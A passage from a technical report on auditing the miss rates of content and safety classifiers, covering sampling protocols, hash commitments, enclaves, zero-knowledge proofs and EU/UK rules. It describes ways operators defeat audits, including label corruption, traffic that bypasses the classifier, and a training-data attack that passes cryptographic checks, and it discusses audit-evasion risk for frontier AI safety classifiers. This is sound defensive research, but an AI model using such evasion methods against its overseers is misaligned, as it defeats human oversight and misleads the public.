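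Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to a family with $d$ separate thresholds. Learning a good model from this family takes roughly $d$ labelled samples, but verifying one takes roughly $\sqrt d$, though the verified model may have up to twice the error of the best one, plus a small margin. The verifier saves samples by testing all the claimed percentages against the true distribution at once instead of estimating each one. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) finds a close link between this kind of test and verification more generally, assuming an honest prover knows the distribution of inputs exactly. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a family for which verifying takes about as many samples as learning.

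Their query delegation method is closer to what an auditor of miss rates needs. The auditor picks the items, the operator labels them, and the auditor independently labels a few to check for lies. In the audit above with 38,600 random items, about 386 are risky. If the true miss rate is 10%, the classifier misses about 39 of them, and the operator has to falsely label at least 27 of those as safe to get down to the permitted 12. An auditor who secretly labels 10.5% of the items, about 4,050, has a 95% chance of including at least one of those 27. If the true miss rate is exactly 5%, the operator may need to hide only seven misses, and the auditor has to label about 13,400 items for the same chance.

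Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, show that with this approach the auditor needs a number of labels proportional to $1/g$, compared with $1/g^2$ without the operator's help, where $g$ is the gap between a rate the auditor should accept and one the auditor should reject. The auditor still has to collect about $1/g^2$ unlabelled items from the live stream, and Couteau et al. prove that no protocol can avoid this when the rates are well away from 0% and 100%.

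Good-faith disagreement about labels undermines the method. If the operator and the auditor label a share $\kappa$ of items differently, the usable gap shrinks from $g$ to $g-2\kappa$. With a gap of three percentage points, disagreement on 1% of items reduces the usable gap to one point, and the auditor needs about nine times as many labels. At 1.5% disagreement, the usable gap is zero and the protocol gives no guarantee.

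For rare risks, far less disagreement is tolerable. At 1% prevalence, the difference between a 2% and a 5% miss rate is 0.03% of all items, so the two parties must disagree on fewer than about one item in 6,700. In the audit of 4,050 relabelled items, disagreement on one item in a thousand would produce about four honest mismatches, more than the two or three deliberate ones the auditor would expect to find if the miss rate were 10%.

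An opponent of the operator could reduce the auditor's work further. In *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025), an auditor decides which of two models is better with help from two competing provers, at least one of them honest. Both provers label the same items. If they disagree, the auditor labels only one of the disputed items itself and from then on believes whichever prover was right. The two sides in a lawsuit could act as the provers.

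The method fails if the two provers collude, or if both are partly right about ambiguous items. The auditor must also be able to obtain the true label of any item they choose. An auditor who learns true labels only from later reports of fraud can't do this, and Canetti and colleagues prove that such an auditor needs more labels as the required accuracy increases.

### Who decides what counts as risky

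Sealed sampling keeps the operator from influencing which items the auditor tests, but it doesn't protect their labels. An operator that controls the labelling can completely corrupt a sealed audit. deVadoss calls this an open problem and regards independent labelling as a job for institutions, because statistical methods can't provide it.

In the audit with 386 risky items, a system with a 10% miss rate would miss about 39. If a labeller wrongly marks 31 of those as safe, the record will contain only eight misses among 355 risky items, and the system will pass. An auditor who checked the sampled positions, the commitment and the arithmetic would find nothing wrong.

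This can happen even when the labeller is honest. Operators often write the policies that define a risky item, and a narrower definition turns some misses into correct decisions. The auditor and the operator therefore have to agree on a written definition before the audit starts, with a rule for borderline cases. The labellers also shouldn't know which items the classifier flagged, as in the Chicago court's protocol.

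An auditor can check the labellers by planting items with known labels or having a second expert review their work, but a thorough search for overlooked misses would require rereading more than 36,000 of the 38,600 items in this audit.

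## What access verification needs, and what present rules provide

An auditor can use a fresh random sample with independent labels to estimate the miss rate of whatever system handled the sampled items. The auditor still has to establish that this system runs every day, with the same settings, on all the operator's traffic. The table lists what the auditor has to link to establish this.

| What the auditor has to pin down | How the certificate fails otherwise |
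|---|---|
| The model | The operator replaces it after the audit |
| The threshold and smoothing bandwidth | The same model misses more at another setting |
| The traffic | Some items pass without ever getting a score |
| The unflagged items | Labels from flagged items alone can't bound the misses |
| The labels | A labeller marks misses as safe |
| The record of attempts | The operator shows only the test that passed |

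An auditor needs to check the threshold and averaging window as well as the model file. Raising the threshold or lengthening the window can multiply the miss rate, as in the earlier examples, without changing the model file.

The overall miss rate also depends on traffic that bypasses the classifier. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of the risky items it scores, but a tenth of all risky items arrive through a route it doesn't cover, such as an old version of an app. The overall miss rate is then 14.5%. An auditor can't detect this from even a complete classifier log, because the log contains only items that the classifier received. The auditor needs a separate count of all incoming items, for example from billing records.

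To count misses, the auditor needs the items, the classifier's decisions and the true labels, but not the model's weights. The most sensitive material is therefore usually users' payments, messages or scans rather than the operator's trade secrets.

### Fixing a version with a hash

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. An operator can use a hash to commit to a configuration without revealing it.

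1. The operator puts the model, the threshold, the smoothing window and the code that prepares the items into one file, and adds a long random number.
2. The operator publishes the file's hash, with a date.
3. The auditor draws the sample only after that date.
4. If a dispute arises, the operator shows the auditor the file, and the auditor recomputes the hash.

The random number stops outsiders from guessing the contents. If the file held only a two-decimal threshold between 0 and 1, a competitor could hash all 101 possible values and see which one matched. An auditor can commit to a sampling plan in the same way, as in the sealed sample of live traffic.

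A hash doesn't show that the live service uses the file. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. In all but the lightest audits, auditors would develop statistical signatures of a model's behaviour to check that the deployed model is the one they audited.

The same kind of check works for a threshold and needs no labels. The auditor sends random items through both the committed version and the live service and compares the decisions. Raising the threshold so that the review load falls from 5.0% to 2.7% changes the decision on 2.3% of items, so about 130 random items have a 95% chance of exposing it. A change that affects only one item in 10,000, such as an exemption for a single customer, would take about 30,000 items to expose with the same probability. The auditor has to be able to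 see each live decision, and the test items must be indistinguishable from ordinary traffic.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can report which program they are running, in a way that the machine's owner can't easily fake.

1. The chip sets aside a protected area of memory (an enclave) that the owner can't read, even with full control of the operating system.
2. When a program starts there, the chip computes the program's hash.
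3. The chip signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
4. The auditor compares the signed hash with the one the operator published.

An operator could run the classifier in an enclave, so that each decision carries a signature showing which version and threshold produced it. Alternatively, the operator and the auditor could agree on a small counting program and run that in the enclave. The program would take the items, decisions and labels, and release only the number of misses and the sample size.

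The signature identifies the program, but it does not show where the data came from or what programs the operator runs elsewhere. Traffic that bypasses the classifier never reaches the enclave. Researchers have extracted secrets from such chips through side effects, so the guarantee depends on the hardware having no exploitable flaw. Human labellers have to read the items outside the enclave. A language model could label them inside it, but the auditor would then have to account for that model's errors.

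According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software for evaluations in enclaves that protects both sides' secrets, but only on small systems that were not in production. The audits that Brundage and colleagues envisage would rely on signed hardware reports only at the highest level of assurance, a level they consider infeasible today.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

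A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator convince an auditor, without revealing the data, that a calculation on it gave a stated result. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) introduces ZKAudit, a protocol built on such proofs.

1. The operator publishes hashes of the training data.
2. A public source of random numbers determines the order in which training uses the examples.
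3. The operator trains the model, proves that it computed each update correctly, and publishes a hash of the final weights.
4. An outsider sends a question in the form of a program, such as one that checks whether a recommender system suppresses certain posts.
5. The operator runs the program on the committed data and weights, then publishes the answer with a proof.

Anyone can check one of these proofs in about 10 milliseconds, but producing one for a single training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. The cheapest audits cost about \$10 for a simple recommender system and \$108 for an image classifier. The models were tiny compared with today's language models.

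Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare this with secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without seeing one another's data. They estimate that training even an eight-layer network this way, with protection against cheating, might need 5 petabytes of network traffic, at a cost of \$450,000.

An audit of misses doesn't need a proof of training, because a given classifier misses the same items however it was trained. The operator only has to prove what the committed classifier, at its committed threshold, decided on each sampled item. To extend the assurance beyond the audit, the operator would also have to attach a proof to every live decision, which means a million proofs for the queue in the running example.

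### Valid proofs and false certificates

ZKAudit does not protect against an operator who manipulates the training data, and Luck and colleagues exploited this weakness in other schemes. Their attack would work as follows on a fraud classifier.

The operator sees the audit items before committing to a model, and adds them to the training data with their correct labels. For each item and each numerical feature, it also adds two near-copies, one with the feature slightly raised and one with it slightly lowered, and labels all the copies safe. It then trains a decision tree until all the examples at the end of each branch have the same label. The finished tree flags an item only if it is nearly identical to one of the frauds in the audit, so it catches all of those frauds but misses nearly all others.

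Every cryptographic proof in this audit would be valid, because the operator did train the tree on the committed data and the committed tree did classify the audit items correctly. But the proofs concern one fixed list of items, and the auditor wants to know about the population those items came from.

Statistical comparisons of the training and audit data can miss the attack because the operator can add more copies of the audit items to the training data. This brings the averages of the two sets closer, so Welch's *t*-test, which compares averages, finds no difference. In experiments on decision trees, the attack also worked when the operator knew only a small part of the audit data. The evidence for neural networks is preliminary.

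Luck and colleagues note that companies auditing another firm's model typically disclose their test data to that firm, and that nothing requires the firm to finalise its model first. Under their repaired protocol, the firm finalises its model before the test data is disclosed.

1. The operator commits to the model.
2. The auditor draws $n$ fresh labelled items from the population.
3. The operator proves that the committed model's error rate on those items is low enough.

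Let $t$ be the error rate the operator has to meet and $d$ a margin for sampling error. The auditor accepts if the observed error rate is at most $t+d$. A model whose true error rate is at most $t$ then fails with probability at most

$$2e^{-2nd^2},$$

and a model whose true error rate exceeds $t+2d$ passes with at most the same probability. Acceptance therefore supports a bound of $t+2d$. With 10,000 items and a margin of two percentage points, both probabilities are below 0.1%. If $t$ is 2%, though, the auditor can conclude only that the error rate is at most 6%. Halving the margin to one point takes 40,000 items and lowers that figure to 4%.

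This bound covers all errors together, so when risky items are rare, a classifier that flags nothing could pass. To bound the miss rate, the auditor has to apply the protocol to a sample of risky items. The formula then requires about 8,200 risky items to distinguish a 2% miss rate from a 5% one (a margin of 1.5 points) with both error probabilities at most 5%. The exact binomial test requires 386. Luck and colleagues' theorem allows any test with known error probabilities, so an auditor can use the binomial test and leave the rest of the protocol unchanged.

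The repaired protocol still assumes that the auditor can draw items from the right population and knows their true labels. If the operator supplies the supposedly random items, or a labeller marks misses as safe, the proof will show only that the calculation was done correctly on the wrong data.

In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) try to avoid relying on a particular test set. They observe that nobody can directly certify how well a model will do on new data, because that depends on data nobody has seen. As a proxy, they repeatedly make small changes to the model's parameters and measure how much its error on the training data rises. Models whose error rises less tend to do better on new data. For one image classifier, proving the result took 89 minutes, compared with an estimated 118,671 hours (over 13 years) to prove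 every step of training.

The proxy can help detect poorly trained models, but it can't certify a miss rate. It does not depend on the threshold, so its value is the same at a setting that misses 5% of risky items as at one that misses 50%. Tan and colleagues also assume that the training data are authentic, which rules out operators who forge them, as in the attack on the decision tree.

### What EU and UK rules require

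A law could require an operator to establish an upper bound on its classifier's miss rate, at a stated confidence, and have an outsider check it. EU and UK rules impose parts of this duty.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to report on how they moderate content, including the accuracy of their automated moderation systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission harmonises transparency reporting rules under Digital Services Act*. Very large platforms and search engines report twice a year, and other services report once a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets a common template, with a section on automated moderation and "indicators of accuracy". Services had to start collecting data for the template in July 2025, and the first reports using it were due in early 2026, according to the European Commission's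 *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations*.

An accuracy figure can mean several things, and most of them are little help in judging how much a classifier misses. The classifier in the running example has a miss rate of 5%. It makes the correct decision on 95.9% of all items, but one that flags nothing would be correct on 99%. Only 19% of the items it flags are risky, yet if it automatically removed the 8,000 items with the highest scores, 99% of those removals would be correct. A platform that learned of its mistakes from appeals would hear mainly about wrongful removals, because people rarely appeal when their own posts stay up. To estimate misses, the platform has to label a random sample of the posts it left up. Calculating a bound from that estimate also requires the number of risky posts in the sample and the number missed.

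The EU's AI Act requires "appropriate accuracy" from high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. Schnurr (2025) discusses this requirement in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, point out that the Act demands documentation of a system's risk management and accuracy without specifying the form of evidence. They find the same gap in the US government's voluntary risk framework and the Council of Europe's AI treaty, neither of which defines acceptable risk as a number.

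Without a rule on evidence, an operator could report 95% recall after testing 20 risky items or 2,000. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the miss rate is 21.6% with one miss in 20 items and about 5.9% with 100 misses in 2,000. Outside scrutiny is also limited. Levy and Perl cite legal research that found providers largely certify their own compliance with the Act.

The UK's Online Safety Act provides for an outside check, but so far only for tools that detect terrorist content and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can issue a Technology Notice requiring a platform to use an accredited tool, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Ofcom publishes article detailing its 2026 priorities for online safety*. For child sexual abuse material, the notice can instead require the platform to make its best efforts to develop or find a tool that meets minimum standards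 of accuracy.

Before Ofcom can require a specific tool, it or a third party it nominates must accredit the tool against those standards, according to Ofcom's *Technology Notices consultation*. The government published the standards on 4 September 2026, in the UK government's *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026). (CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse.)

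MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom, in its May advice on the standards, backed audit-based accreditation and rejected mandatory independent testing. Without a fresh sample, an accreditor can't rule out that the developer left out failed attempts or tested the tool on items used to develop it.

Accrediting a tool also differs from certifying a platform's queue, because the miss rate measured in an accreditation test carries over to a platform only if the platform uses the same threshold and receives similar content. A platform that raised the threshold to give its moderators less to review would be using the accredited tool at a setting the test did not cover.

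### What developers publish about their classifiers

AI developers face the same question about the classifiers that guard their models. Anthropic has published a refusal rate on ordinary traffic and a count of successful attack strategies for its weapons classifiers, but an outsider can't calculate a miss rate from these figures.

An auditor could measure a miss rate on test prompts if the developer allowed the classifier to be switched on and off. Suppose 400 prompts produce harmful answers with the classifier off, and the auditor resends them with it on. If eight harmful answers get through, the observed miss rate is 2%, and the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 3.6%. The auditor has to fix the set of prompts beforehand, treat near-copies as one prompt, and count an answer as a miss only if the classifier let it through. The bound then applies to prompts like these, but real attackers'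 requests may be quite different.

### Two accounts of outside assessment

Brundage and colleagues include this kind of switching in the access auditors would typically get, even in their lightest audits. They define four levels of assurance by how much the auditor must take on trust. The costs are loose estimates, and the dates are what they expected in January 2026.

| Level | Rough cost | What the auditor still takes on trust | When feasible |
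|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | \$300,000–600,000 | Most of what the company states | Already |
| 2. Moderate | \$1 million or more | That unexamined areas resemble examined ones, and that the company is not actively deceiving | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3. High | Several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
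| 4. Very high | Several million dollars a year | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend the first level for all frontier companies and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. At the second level, auditors would rerun some of a company's evaluations, which can reveal that it reported only favourable results. The findings would expire automatically when their assumptions no longer held.

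These levels measure how well an auditor can resist deception, and they set no error rate or statistical confidence. One example conclusion at the first level is that a three-week evaluation "found no evidence" that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That sentence would be equally true whether the evaluation used ten test prompts or 10,000. An auditor can attach a binomial bound to a result at any level but has to report the number of trials and how they were chosen.

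Typical access at the first two levels also doesn't include a random sample of users' traffic. At 1% prevalence, auditors would need to label about 38,600 random items to find 386 risky ones. At \$2 a label, that would cost about \$77,000, much less than even a first-level audit. If only one exchange in 100,000 is risky, finding the same number would take 38.6 million labels and cost about \$77 million. For rare kinds of misuse, auditors will therefore have to rely mainly on test prompts, however much access they get.

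A company might also try several auditors until one passes it, which raises the chance of a false certificate just as discarding failed tests does. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to prevent this, and they want alternatives to the usual arrangement in which the audited company pays. For a statistical certificate, the contract terms would have to include a shared record of every audit a company starts, including those it abandons.

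The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives outsiders a smaller role. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessments as a complement to a company's internal work. Developers choose when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessment goes. The report says assessors should receive only the information they need, and that training data and model weights should be protected. The Forum also acknowledges that no technical standards exist yet for evaluating dangerous capabilities, which makes it hard to compare different assessors' results.

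One method the Forum describes is replication, in which an assessor reruns the developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring. This can expose errors in how the developer ran the tests, but it repeats any fault in the choice of prompts. If the developer's prompts include none of the kind that the classifier misses, the assessor will find the same high recall. The Forum also describes assessments in which outsiders choose their own methods, and these could find the kind of prompt the developer left out. The Forum concedes that document reviews have a further weakness, because they describe the intended design at one moment, and the system in operation may differ or change later.

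An auditor can measure misses without the weights or the training data, so giving assessors only the minimum information need not prevent an audit. But that minimum includes the threshold, the decisions on live items and a random sample of unflagged items. If the developer alone decides what is necessary, it can withhold these. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define their own measures and criteria, which would reduce this risk.

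### A failure rate set by a regulator

Levy and Perl propose separating the choice of an acceptable failure rate from the test of whether a system meets it. A public authority first announces the highest failure rate it will accept and the range of inputs to which that limit applies. The developer must then use a statistical test to show that an upper bound on the system's failure rate is below the limit. Anyone can repeat the test against the same limit, which can show that a certificate is wrong. The proposal is modeled on aviation, where the most critical functions may fail at most once in a billion hours.

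Setting the figure publicly in advance prevents an operator from choosing a target after seeing its results. But the recommended second-stage test starts with inputs the classifier already gets right and estimates how often small changes, such as glare on a camera image, would make it go wrong, so it doesn't measure misses.

1. Take an input that the classifier handles correctly and make many slightly altered copies.
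2. Record the classifier's highest confidence in a wrong answer on each copy.
3. Check whether these values follow a bell curve, and transform them if they don't.
4. Use the curve to estimate how often the wrong answer would win.
5. Average the result over many inputs and add a margin for sampling error.

Suppose a classifier misses 10% of risky items outright but is completely stable on the other 90%. The test would discard that 10% at the start and give a failure rate near zero. Levy and Perl also exclude deliberate attacks and inputs outside the announced range, so the certificate would not cover a new kind of fraud.

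The guarantee also depends on the values following a normal distribution. When researchers tested language models by changing single characters, the values often did not follow one, even after transformation. The estimates were still close to the exact figures, for example 94.44% compared with 94.61%. But that difference of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as a failure rate of one in a billion.

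Levy and Perl use the aviation figure in their own example, an automatic braking system, which they present as a proof of concept. They suggest calculating the sample size from Hoeffding's inequality. For a rate of one in a billion per trial, at 99% confidence, this requires more than two billion billion trials, even if the system never fails. The exact formula for zero failures still requires 4.6 billion.

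An authority could keep the first stage and replace the second with the binomial test. It would have to announce a limit on the miss rate, a confidence level, a definition of "risky" and the population covered. An independent auditor would then test fresh risky items from the live stream. The limit would have to be high enough to test with a sample of practical size, which rules out very low limits when risky items are rare.
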